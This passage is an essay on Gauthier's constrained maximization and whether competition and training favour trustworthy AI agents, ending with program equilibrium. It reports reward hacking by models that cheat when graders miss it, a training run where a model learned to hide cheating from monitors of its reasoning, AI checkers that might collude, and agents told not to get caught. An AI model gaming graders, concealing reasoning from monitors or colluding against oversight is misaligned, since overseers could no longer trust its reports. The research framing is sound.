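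Gauthier later argued directly for his view, without starting from the self-interest theory. Parfit understood him to be saying that we will do better if we believe this view, and replied that a useful belief can be false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and are wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but false. Gauthier accepted that it could be rational to hold false beliefs about rationality if a demon rewarded them. Parfit concluded that Gauthier could show at most that the rationality of morality is a useful illusion.

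### Judging a plan as a whole

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) offers a stronger argument, using a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The one whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the help. He is also a poor liar, so he can get his neighbor's help only by sincerely assuring him that he will return it.

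The farmer would do best by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it. He might end up doing this, but he can't plan to, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. Likewise, the borrower can plan to promise and repay, which brings her 4, or to do without the loan, which leaves her with 2. She can't plan to get 6 by promising sincerely and then defaulting.

Gauthier argues that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go as well as possible. The effects that count are those of the acts it leads you to choose and of the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere promise. On his view, an act is rational if rational deliberation supports it, even if another act would be better for you from that moment on.

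Parfit replies that the borrower's plan depends on her intention to repay, and that repaying is only an unwelcome side effect. The plan would work even better if she could get the loan and then default. Gauthier thinks she can't form the intention unless she believes she will have good reason to carry it out. They disagree about whether a single act can be judged by a standard of its own, as a belief can be judged by whether it is true. Parfit assumes it can, while Gauthier thinks we can judge an act only through the deliberation that produces it, and neither can refute the other without assuming his own answer.

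In the 1994 paper, Gauthier also argues that it is rational to keep a commitment only if you end up better off than if you had never made it. The borrower passes this test, ending up with 4 instead of 2. A farmer whose threat to attack has failed to deter a sheep thief does not, because attacking would leave him worse off than if he had never made the threat. It is therefore irrational for him to attack, and if he knows this, he can't sincerely threaten to. Gauthier had previously defended nuclear deterrence, and he acknowledged that this account undermined his defense.

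The same test rules out some worthwhile promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help with a neighbor has an 80 percent chance of leaving you with 8 and a 20 percent chance of leaving you with 0. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, and you get 5 without it, so you would like to promise your help in return. But if you are unlucky, keeping the promise leaves you with 0 instead of 5, so the test implies that you should break it. Your neighbor gets 10 if you return his help and 0 if you don't, so helping you gets him 8 on average. He refuses because that gets him 9.

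One possible repair, counting a chance of benefit as a benefit in itself, would also make it rational to carry out some failed threats, because those threats had a chance of succeeding.

Gauthier's own solution is to judge general policies. A firm might gain overall from a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices, even if it loses money in a particular case. It should still retaliate in that case, because it is better off than if it had never had the policy. But this reasoning also applies to the castaway whose policy of ignoring threats once saved his life. He is better off than if he had never adopted it, so Gauthier again seems to imply that he should let the bomb go off.

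### Would you drink the toxin?

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that separates the rationality of an intention from the rationality of carrying it out. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, you will receive the money hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you don't.

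You have an excellent reason to form the intention. But tomorrow afternoon you will have nothing to gain by drinking, and you know that now. Kavka thinks it would be irrational to drink. If he is right, a rational person who understands the offer will have trouble forming the intention, and so will miss out on the money.

Gauthier would drink the toxin. He imagines that you could convince the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that will release the toxin in the morning. Most people would put up with that for a million dollars. Simply deciding to drink is more comfortable and has the same result, so Gauthier thinks it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin."

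The couch example shows that it can be worth making sure you will drink the toxin, which Parfit would accept. It doesn't show that drinking is rational, because a person strapped to a couch doesn't choose to drink. Moral intuitions may also explain some of the appeal of Gauthier's view. Repaying a loan seems more reasonable than drinking the toxin, even though both carry out an intention that has already brought its benefit. The obvious difference is that defaulting wrongs the lender, while pouring the toxin away harms nobody. If that is why repaying seems more reasonable, our reaction depends on morality and can't help Gauthier derive morality from self-interest.

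### Keeping a resolution

In *Two Gauthiers?*, a paper on Gauthier's 1986 book, MacIntosh (1989) argues that by Gauthier's own standard, the borrower should default. Once she has the money, straightforward maximization is her most useful disposition. If rational acts are those that come from the most useful disposition, she should change her disposition and keep the money. Lenders can predict this, so they won't lend to her.

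Dean replies that if a policy is the best one for a situation, it is perverse to say that it becomes wrong just because the situation arises. This is a good reply if we evaluate the policy from the beginning, but MacIntosh asks why the borrower should still evaluate it that way when she is free to choose again.

McClennen answers that a rational agent can be resolute, meaning that she decides on a plan and later follows it because she decided on it. Her preferences among acts depend on the plan. She might keep money she found in the street but prefer to repay money she had resolved to repay. On this account, she never acts against the preferences she has at the time, so McClennen thinks it may be misleading to call her constrained. He argues that such context-dependent preferences can be useful, and hence rational, though most theorists regard them as irrational.

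It is less clear why the borrower's later self should cooperate with her earlier self. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the later self has an incentive to cooperate when being resolute gives the best outcome for the person as a whole. But MacIntosh sees no reason for the borrower to keep her resolution if she still prefers 6 to 4.

### Changing what you want

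MacIntosh thinks Gauthier has to choose between two ideas of a disposition. It could be a mechanism that makes the borrower repay even though she would prefer to keep the money. It may be rational to install the mechanism, but the repayment it causes isn't a rational, voluntary act. Or the disposition could be a new preference for keeping agreements with people who share that preference. Repaying is then rational in the ordinary sense, because it is what she most wants to do.

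MacIntosh recommends the new preference. Suppose the borrower comes to value keeping faith at 3. Repaying is then worth 7 to her (4 + 3), while defaulting is still worth 6. The change also serves her original goals, because it gets her the loan. She has no reason to change back after receiving the money, since changing back would lead her to default, which she no longer wants to do.

This solves the problem, but only by giving up the idea that a constrained maximizer acts against her own preferences. She now resembles Frank's borrower, for whom guilt makes repaying the better choice. The difference is that Frank's borrower needn't have acquired her guilt for its benefits.

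People may also be unable to change their preferences on demand. To win the million dollars, you would have until midnight to make yourself want to drink the toxin. MacIntosh (2013) argues in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that a fully rational person's desires would change automatically whenever the change served her existing desires, just as her beliefs change in response to evidence, but few real people are like this.

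The 2013 paper applies the same reasoning to threats. Someone who hates all harm might come to want to retaliate against an attacker, because sincerely intending to retaliate makes an attack less likely. If the attack happens anyway, her retaliation will cause pointless harm but be rational by her new preferences. MacIntosh accepts this result, but it means his proposal makes threats rational along with promises.

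### Choosing policies instead of acts

Some decision theorists have tried to avoid the problem by changing what an agent evaluates. Their usual example, Parfit's hitchhiker, comes from a case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You are stranded in a desert and will die unless a passing driver takes you to town. The driver is good at reading people and will help only if he expects you to pay him afterward. Once you arrive, you are safe and gain nothing by paying, but if you are the kind of person who would then refuse, he leaves you in the desert.

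On the standard theories, you should not pay once you know you are safe. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, you should follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you were in. In functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, you treat your choice as the output of a decision procedure and choose the output that would lead to the best results everywhere that procedure matters, including in the driver's prediction. Under both theories, you should pay.

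In the lending example, this advice depends on how well the lender can read borrowers. Suppose he judges them correctly with probability *a* and lends only to those he expects to repay. A borrower with a policy of repaying then gets 4*a* + 2(1 − *a*) = 2 + 2*a* on average, while one with a policy of defaulting gets 6(1 − *a*) + 2*a* = 6 − 4*a*. Repaying is the better policy only if *a* is above two thirds.

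If lenders judged borrowers only as well as the players in Frank's 1993 experiment judged each other, a policy of repaying would bring 3.8 on average and a policy of defaulting 4.4. A selfish agent that chose policies instead of acts would therefore default. These theories can justify paying a driver who reads people very well, but not honesty toward everyone.

Updateless decision theory handles the drug example better than Gauthier does, because the robber's decision to leave doesn't depend on whether the man would burn his manuscripts. It has more trouble with the bomb example. If ignoring all threats was the best policy when the castaway adopted it, the theory tells him to follow that policy even when he knows he is about to die.

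### A bargain that nobody made

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly sympathetic to paying in cases like Parfit's hitchhiker, but he thinks Gauthier needs a starting point that is harder to justify. The hitchhiker problem specifies that you judge your policy from before the driver decides. Real life specifies no such point, and Gauthier picks one that never existed, since his moral principles are the ones people would have agreed to in an imaginary bargain.

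Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an eccentric who offers you ten million dollars to press a button. Pressing it will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out some of your hair whenever you hear someone shout "Eureka!" It would be rational to press it. But if you turned the offer down, or never received it, it would be absurd to tear out your hair just because you would have had good reason to acquire the disposition in other circumstances. Gauthier therefore has to explain why his imaginary bargain binds people when so many other imaginary deals do not.

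Gauthier replied that following the principles of the imaginary bargain brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Many people would value such a society, but a purely selfish person has no reason to. The objection affects Gauthier's larger claim that self-interest gives us reason to follow a whole system of morality we never agreed to, but not the case of the borrower, who actually made a promise to the lender.

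### Agents that can revise themselves

Selection can spread a disposition even if Parfit is right that acting on it can be irrational. If people prone to guilt do better than others, guilt will become more common. The dispute matters more for agents that can examine and change their own dispositions.

Suppose the borrower is trustworthy today, but there is a probability *d* that she will abandon her disposition and default after she gets the money. The lender expects 4(1 − *d*) from lending and 2 from keeping his money, so he should lend only if *d* is below 50 percent. He therefore has to judge whether her disposition will last, as well as whether she has it now.

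A borrower who accepts Gauthier's view, or who has come to value keeping faith for its own sake, has no reason to drop her disposition to repay. A borrower who agrees with Parfit would want to drop it as soon as she has the money. She might not even be able to form a sincere intention to repay, since she expects to think that repaying is irrational. Parfit allows that people in this position may need indirect methods such as hypnosis or drugs. By her own standard, it would be rational to use one before asking for the loan, provided that she can't easily undo it and the lender can see that she can't.

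## Would competition and training favor constrained AI agents?

Parfit allowed that a person might need hypnosis or drugs to make herself trustworthy. A developer can try to train an AI model to be trustworthy, and can later train it to be something else. Developers compete for customers, and AI agents will compete for deals as they take over more buying, selling and negotiating. Writers disagree about whether this competition will favor agents that keep their agreements.

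### The case that competition produces cooperation

In a keynote talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a society of AIs might develop values similar to human ones, even under intense competition. He was responding to the fear that if trillions of AIs compete hard enough, they will all end up caring only about power and reproduction, because any other value would be a handicap. Millidge points out that humans evolved under intense competition and still came to value friendship, kindness and justice. He thinks this happened because a group whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight alone, as long as the group can stop its members from cheating. In his view, anger helps prevent cheating, and societies teach values such as honor and duty for the same reason.

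He expects this only under certain conditions:

- **Comparable power.** An agent stronger than all the others combined can do as it likes.
- **Gains from trade.** Agents with completely opposed goals have nothing to offer each other.
- **Cheating that agents can prevent, but only with effort.** Many human values exist to prevent cheating and deception, and would lose their purpose if cheating were impossible.
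- **Memory and reputation.** Agents must meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.
- **Communication.** Large-scale cooperation is hard without it.
- **Limits on computation.** A rule such as "don't steal" saves an agent from working out each time whether stealing would pay.

Limits on computation can favor agents that always keep their word. Suppose an agent gets 4 from each deal by keeping its word, and in one deal in ten it could safely cheat and get 6. Identifying those deals would gain it 0.2 per deal on average, so if the computation reduces its payoff by more than that, it does better to always keep its word. This advantage disappears as computation becomes more efficient. Millidge accepts that very capable AIs might calculate endlessly when to defect, though he adds that the answer might be never. But Jordan and colleagues found that people put more trust in helpers who didn't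 calculate. If AI agents can tell whether a partner is calculating, an agent could still benefit from not calculating, however efficient computation becomes.

Millidge also doubts that AIs will meet some of his other conditions. A few might become much more powerful than the rest, although he notes that an agent stronger than any other is not necessarily stronger than all of them together. Others might merge instead of trading. An AI with a single fixed goal would have fewer opportunities to trade than people do, since people want many different things.

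Even if his forecast is right, the resulting agents might not be constrained. Most of his conditions are the ones that make honesty advantageous in repeated games, where a straightforward maximizer will also protect its reputation. Such an agent will cheat when it expects no consequences. Some readers of the talk similarly objected that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation is useful will stop when it isn't.

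### The case that competition produces selfishness

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will probably favor selfish AIs. He calls an AI selfish if its behavior helps its own traits spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some types spread faster than others. AI models vary, developers base new models on old ones, and companies copy whatever succeeds.

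Hendrycks imagines companies that tell their agents not to break the law, and a less responsible company that tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can, and more, so he expects it to do better in general and weaker constraints to spread.

As the lending example shows, however, having more options can leave an agent worse off if others know about them. A lender who knows that an agent obeys the law only when someone is watching may refuse to deal with it. Hendrycks's argument works when others can't tell the two kinds of agent apart, or when the people harmed have no choice, like the neighbors of a polluting factory.

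Hendrycks accepts that AIs might cooperate with each other, but worries that they will have little to gain from cooperating with humans once they are far more capable than us. This is compatible with much of Millidge's forecast, since AIs could keep agreements among themselves and still treat humans badly. Gauthier's theory offers humans little protection, because a constrained maximizer keeps only agreements that benefit both sides. Hendrycks doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, and suggests that developers could oppose these pressures with better training objectives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions that restrain selfish AIs.

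In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two ways in which good values could lose. One is the kind of competition seen in an arms race, where every side would prefer that they all spent less on weapons. Since everyone would gain from an agreement to stop, better ways of making credible commitments could solve the problem.

In other cases, good values are a handicap in themselves. An agent with good values can often gain resources the same way its rivals do, and differ only in how it uses them. Carlsmith lists cases where it can't. Its rivals may be willing to lie, cheat and steal, or may use methods that cause great suffering. It may have to protect vulnerable humans when its rivals don't. Or it may face what Carlsmith calls "locusts," which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. An agreement to slow down would not appeal to them, so others may have to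 limit the competition itself.

Constraint is a handicap because a constrained agent can't copy a rival that makes promises and then breaks them. But if agents are translucent, the rival has a handicap too, because it can't easily copy the recognizable trustworthiness that attracts partners to the constrained agent. Which handicap is worse depends on how well agents can judge each other and how freely they can choose their partners.

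### Who does the selecting?

Selection on AI agents happens in several ways, and each can favor different traits.

| Who or what selects | Evidence available | Traits favored |
|---|---|---|
| **Partners choosing whom to deal with** | Past conduct, and perhaps the agent's design | Keeping agreements with partners |
| **Customers choosing a model** | Price, performance and reputation | Serving the customer |
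| **Developers deciding how a model should behave** | Tests and some of the model's inner workings | Whatever the developer values |
| **Reward in training** | Whatever the grader measures | Scoring well |

Frank and Gauthier relied on partner choice, which could work better for AI agents than for people. Copies of the same model have similar dispositions, so people who catch one copy cheating learn something about the others. If victims discover one act of cheating in ten, a person who cheats once has a 90 percent chance of getting away with it. If 50 copies of a model each cheat once, the chance that nobody notices any of them is about 0.5 percent. But a model's good record may be a poor guide to how the next agent will behave, because developers can change a model without changing its name and users can give different instructions to different copies.

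A customer that uses an agent to borrow money wants the agent to be honest with the customer, but may not care whether it is honest with lenders. As calculated earlier, a customer that cares only about its payoff will prefer an agent that defaults unless lenders judge borrowers correctly more than two thirds of the time. Customer demand therefore does little on its own to favor agents that are honest with third parties, unless the law holds customers responsible for what their agents do.

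There is little direct evidence on whether buyers reward trustworthy models. Hendrycks acknowledged in 2023 that developers had some economic incentives to make models safer, but he thought the demand for performance outweighed them. We can't tell from sales figures alone, because models also differ in ability and price. A better test would compare the sales of two similar models after news that one had deceived people. It would also need to separate cases where the model deceived its own users from cases where it deceived others on their behalf.

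For now, constraints on AI models come largely from developers' deliberate choices. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It also states that when aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, but had not yet used it in training. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

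A model that follows Microsoft's rule will sometimes fail where a less constrained rival succeeds, so a buyer who only counts finished tasks will prefer the rival. These documents are evidence that competition has not yet stopped companies from writing in constraints, but not that competition favors constraint, because the companies chose to include them. The documents are mainly about obeying rules and accepting human control, which is different from keeping agreements with other agents.

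### Rewards that work like guilt

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. Developers can lower the reward when the model betrays a partner, much as guilt makes cheating less attractive to a person.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When they rewarded the model with the game's payoffs, it learned to defect. When they penalized it for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, it almost stopped doing so. The model could still defend itself, because the penalty did not apply to defecting against a defector.

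Tennant and colleagues also tried a utilitarian reward, based on the players' combined payoff. At the standard payoffs, cooperating raises the total from 6 to 8 if the other player cooperates, and from 4 to 6 if the other player defects. A model rewarded only for the total therefore earns a higher reward by cooperating, even with a partner who always exploits it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes earlier studies in which ethical constraints similarly encouraged models to cooperate but could make them easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

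The comparison with guilt applies only during training. Afterwards, the model loses nothing when it defects. If it still cooperates, that is because training has given it a disposition to cooperate, which makes it more like Gauthier's agent than Frank's. It is unclear how general that disposition is. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that Tennant and colleagues tested the model on games similar to the ones they trained it on, and that they focused on its choices and ignored the reasoning behind them.

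The size of the penalty also matters. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to set it using data from people. In an earlier experiment, 40 participants chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well as themselves. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered participants' happiness when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. This gave a guilt weight of 1.118. They then trained pairs of small neural networks on a similar task. Whenever an agent chose the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average payoff, they subtracted the shortfall times the guilt weight from the agent's reward.

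| | Guilt weight | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agents** | 0 | 10.1% |
| **Agents with a weak penalty** | 0.5 | 15.0% |
| **Agents with a penalty equal to the shortfall** | 1 | 39.8% |
| **Agents with the penalty estimated from people** | 1.118 | 45.9% |
| **People choosing for themselves and a partner** | | 48.4% |

The close match with people may be luck. The standard error of the guilt weight was 7.39, so the data are consistent with people feeling no guilt. Each version of the agents was also trained only once. The experiment is better evidence that penalties change behavior than that 1.118 is the right size for the penalty.

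It also shows that which agents are favored depends on who is selecting. The selfish agents had the highest total return, 22.7, compared with 18.4 for the agents with the guilt penalty estimated from people. Mehta and Shah point out that someone choosing by return alone would pick the selfish agents, but someone choosing by similarity to people would pick the guilty ones. Most of the difference in returns seems to come from the penalties themselves. Adding them back raises 18.4 to about 21.3, so guilt may have reduced the agents' material returns only slightly.

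### What models learn from their own payoffs

Developers might not add any moral reward. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when each model learns only to increase its own payoff in three repeated two-player games. One was a prisoner's dilemma, with its name and usual labels removed so that the models couldn't rely on having read about it.

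In another game, players divided items that they valued differently. Suppose there are ten hats, each worth 10 to you and 1 to me, and ten books, each worth 1 to you and 10 to me. We each say how many of each we want, and if we both ask for all of something, we each get half. If you ask only for the hats and I ask only for the books, we each get 100. If you ask for everything while I ask only for the books, you get 105 and I get 50. If we both ask for everything, we each get 55. Asking for everything always gets a player 5 more and leaves the other with 50 less.

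In the third game, players sent each other a message before dividing some coins. Each player knew a different half of the information that determined what the coins were worth to each of them, so they did best by communicating honestly.

Piche and colleagues trained several language models on these games. The models tended to cooperate at first because of their earlier training, but they became greedy in all three games, and their average payoffs fell to the level of mutual greed. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that cooperated too readily. This supports Hendrycks's forecast, because nobody had tried to make the models greedy.

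The researchers then tried a training method called Advantage Alignment. It strengthens actions that benefit the other player when the agent has recently been doing well, and weakens them when the agent has been doing badly. Models trained this way cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. A greedy agent that trained against one of these models moved toward cooperation instead of learning to exploit it.

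That result fits Millidge's forecast, since the agents were still pursuing their own payoffs. But the method requires knowing during training how well the other player is doing, and rival companies might not share that information. The games were also repeated, so the models learned reciprocity. It is not clear that they would keep a promise in a one-time deal.

In these training experiments, Tennant, Mehta, Piche and their colleagues all assigned agents their partners, so a greedy agent could not lose business to a more trustworthy one. The experiments therefore did not test the main advantage that Frank and Gauthier claim for constraint, which is being chosen as a partner.

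### When the grader sees only behavior

Training can also reward mimics. Suppose a model gets a reward of 4 for doing a task honestly, 6 for a shortcut that the grader misses, and 0 for one it catches. The shortcut has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being caught is below one third.

Unlike an honest model, a mimic takes shortcuts, but only when they are worth the risk. The grader has a 90 percent chance of catching a shortcut on half of the tasks and a 10 percent chance on the rest. The honest model always gets 4. The mimic also gets 4 on the closely checked tasks, where it behaves honestly, but averages 5.4 on the others, for an overall average of 4.7. A harsher penalty would make the mimic more careful, but a mimic that judges the risks correctly never averages less than the honest model. If the grader caught every shortcut, the two would behave and score the same.

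Training could still produce the honest model. Always following a rule is simpler than estimating the chance of being caught each time, so a model might learn the rule first. But the reward itself doesn't favor honesty over a good imitation of it.

A grader might try to solve this by looking for signs of bad intentions, as Frank's partners look for a blush. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a plan to cheat. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any Google product, in which a penalty for cheating accidentally also affected the written reasoning.

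Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results: over the course of training, the model's use of words related to cheating fell by 61 percent, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of its cheating that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the signs are a good measure of cheating, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

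This is only one small run, but it points to a weakness in applying Frank's argument to AI. His argument depends on signs that are hard to control, and training can teach a model to control a sign if the sign affects its reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Leaving the reasoning alone makes it more likely to remain informative.

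### What would decide between the forecasts

Much depends on whether agents can tell constrained partners from mimics. People probably can't do this well enough after a short conversation, but AI agents that can read each other's programs might. If they can't, Hendrycks's point that weaker constraints give an agent more options becomes much stronger.

Researchers could also test whether constraint survives competition. They could mix constrained and unconstrained models, let them choose their partners, and keep training each model with its own profits as the reward. They could occasionally include deals that were clearly the last and in which cheating would never be discovered, to test whether any remaining honesty was more than concern for reputation. If constrained models kept their share of the business and still kept their word in those deals, that would support an optimistic forecast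 about constraint as well as cooperation. If they lost business or became mimics, Hendrycks's forecast would look more likely.

Such an experiment would not show how AIs will treat people, which depends partly on whether people still have something AIs need, such as control over electricity, computer chips or the legal right to own property. As long as people have something AIs need, even a straightforward maximizer could have reason to keep its agreements with them. If they have nothing AIs need, a disposition to keep only mutually beneficial agreements would not protect them, and they would have to rely on AIs that care about them for other reasons.

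## Commitment between agents that can read each other's code

A borrower who wants to show that she will repay a loan can offer her word, her facial expressions and her record as evidence. If a computer program decides whether to repay, its owner can show the lender the code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program, the programs read each other's code, and their outputs become the players' moves. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player could gain by submitting a different one.

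### A program that cooperates with its copies

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two match and defects if they don't. If Ann and Ben both submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 4. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 2. Neither can gain by switching, even though they play only once.

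Comparing source code also avoids the potential circularity in the definition of a constrained maximizer, because a program can compare two texts without first working out what either program will do.

But the match has to be exact. In an interview by Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break the match. Writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" would also break it, although this is the same rule in a different order. People who write their programs independently would therefore defect against each other.

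### Cooperation by proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious way to find out what it does is to run it, but if Ann's program runs Ben's and Ben's runs Ann's, neither ever finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

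When two FairBots meet, each one's action depends on the other's, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Under the theorem, if a proof system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true," it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Suppose P is provable. Then there is a proof that Ben's program cooperates, and a proof that Ann's does.
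2. Ann's program would find the proof about Ben's and cooperate. Ben's program would do the same.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The proof system can establish this from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the proof system can prove P.
5. Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

Two constrained maximizers could get stuck waiting for each other, but FairBots avoid this because each one requires a proof that the other will cooperate. By the same argument, two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting.

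*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives other examples of such surprises. It leaves open what happens when a FairBot with a limit on proof length meets one of the trusting programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that this FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates, so the trusting program gets 0.

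The limit on proof length matters because a search without one might never end. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) adapts Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, which means a computer could run FairBot, though perhaps very slowly.

FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which Barasz and colleagues consider a fault. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator wouldn't, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 6, much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. Barasz and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a cold virus "cooperates" with you by not making you sicker, yet you wouldn't infect your friends to repay it. Even if that is right about viruses, it is a poor reason to exploit a trusting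 person.

### Cooperation by simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a way to let programs run each other without going on forever. His program has a small probability of cooperating without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies what that program does.

Suppose Ann and Ben both submit this program with the probability set at 10 percent. Ann's program cooperates outright one time in ten. Otherwise it runs Ben's program, which follows the same rule and may run Ann's, and so on. Eventually one run cooperates outright, and each earlier run copies that move, back to the first. The chain contains ten runs on average.

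If the probability is ε, an unconditional defector gets 6 with probability ε and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + 4ε. So ε must be at most one half for defecting to be no better than cooperating. At 10 percent, a defector averages 2.4. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with each simulation standing in for an earlier round.

In larger groups, the number of simulations keeps growing. With three players and the same 10 percent, each run starts an average of 1.8 new runs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study simulating programs that support a wider range of outcomes. They prove that without a shared source of random numbers, such programs can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

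Programmers don't have to agree on a method for their programs to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program can all cooperate with one another. The table gives the average payoff to the program named on the left when ε is 10 percent.

| | Meets copy-matcher | Meets FairBot | Meets simulator | Meets unconditional cooperator | Meets unconditional defector |
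|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matcher** | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 6 | 2 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Simulator** | 1.8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 |

### Why constraint can pay for a small minority

FairBots always recognize each other and never cooperate with a defector, so they meet Gauthier's break-even condition no matter how rare they are. If one program in a hundred is a FairBot and the rest are defectors, FairBots get an average payoff of 2.02 and defectors get 2. Constraint can therefore begin in a population of unconstrained agents if they can read each other's code. Gauthier had trouble explaining how it could begin there.

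Copy-matchers also meet the condition, because defectors can't exploit them either. Their fragility only reduces what they gain. If half the population are copy-matchers, split evenly among ten versions that don't recognize each other, each copy-matcher averages 2.1, rather than the 3 it would average if they all shared one version.

The simulator cooperates with a defector one time in ten, so it does better than defectors only if simulators make up more than a ninth of the population. Setting ε at 1 percent lowers that threshold to just over 1 percent, but the average chain of simulations then contains 100 runs.

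Submitting a program also avoids the dispute over whether a borrower should repay once she has the money. She chooses only which program to submit, much as some decision theories recommend choosing a policy rather than individual acts, and the program then determines whether she repays. The dispute returns if she can replace the program after receiving the loan.

Duclaux and colleagues tested how a mixture of eight programs would evolve if the more successful ones spread. The game had equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and no cooperation, but every population they simulated ended in full cooperation. In most of them, FairBot shared the population with unconditional cooperators and a program resembling tit-for-tat. Other programs could have exploited either of those two, but they could not have exploited FairBot.

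### Bad equilibria and committed threats

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. At the standard payoffs, that minimum is 2, so programs can sustain very unequal deals.

Ann could submit a program that defects 40 percent of the time if Ben's program always cooperates, and defects every time if it doesn't. Ben averages 2.4 by accepting and gets 2 by refusing, so he does best to accept, and Ann averages 4.8. If Ben submits the same kind of program, both programs defect and each player gets 2.

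Gauthier hoped to exclude such bargains by building fairness into the disposition, but being able to read code gives Ann no reason to be fair. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their programs don't solve bargaining problems. They also point out that no program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent could be written to punish any feature of its code.

Programs can make extortion more credible as well. The neighbor who wants the farmer's sheep could submit a program that burns his barn unless he hands them over. If the farmer has already published a program that ignores threats, she gains nothing by threatening him. But if she publishes first, he is better off giving in. As in Schelling's examples, the advantage can go to whoever commits first.

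### When others can see only part of the code

Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, not transparent. Duclaux and colleagues model something similar by giving each program only the probabilities of facing different programs. A program cooperates if it is likely enough to be facing a program it would cooperate with.

When programs required a chance of at least 80 percent, cooperation appeared abruptly. If the available information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the other program's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Cooperation took much less information when programs required only a 50 percent chance, and complete transparency when they required certainty. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on which of them are hard to tell apart with the available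 information. This cooperation could be dangerous, according to the paper, because AI systems assigned to check each other might collude.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that making code visible doesn't help if each player can always replace a program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. In that case, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomize are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Commitment therefore depends on whether the program on display is the one that makes the decision.

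### From short programs to neural networks

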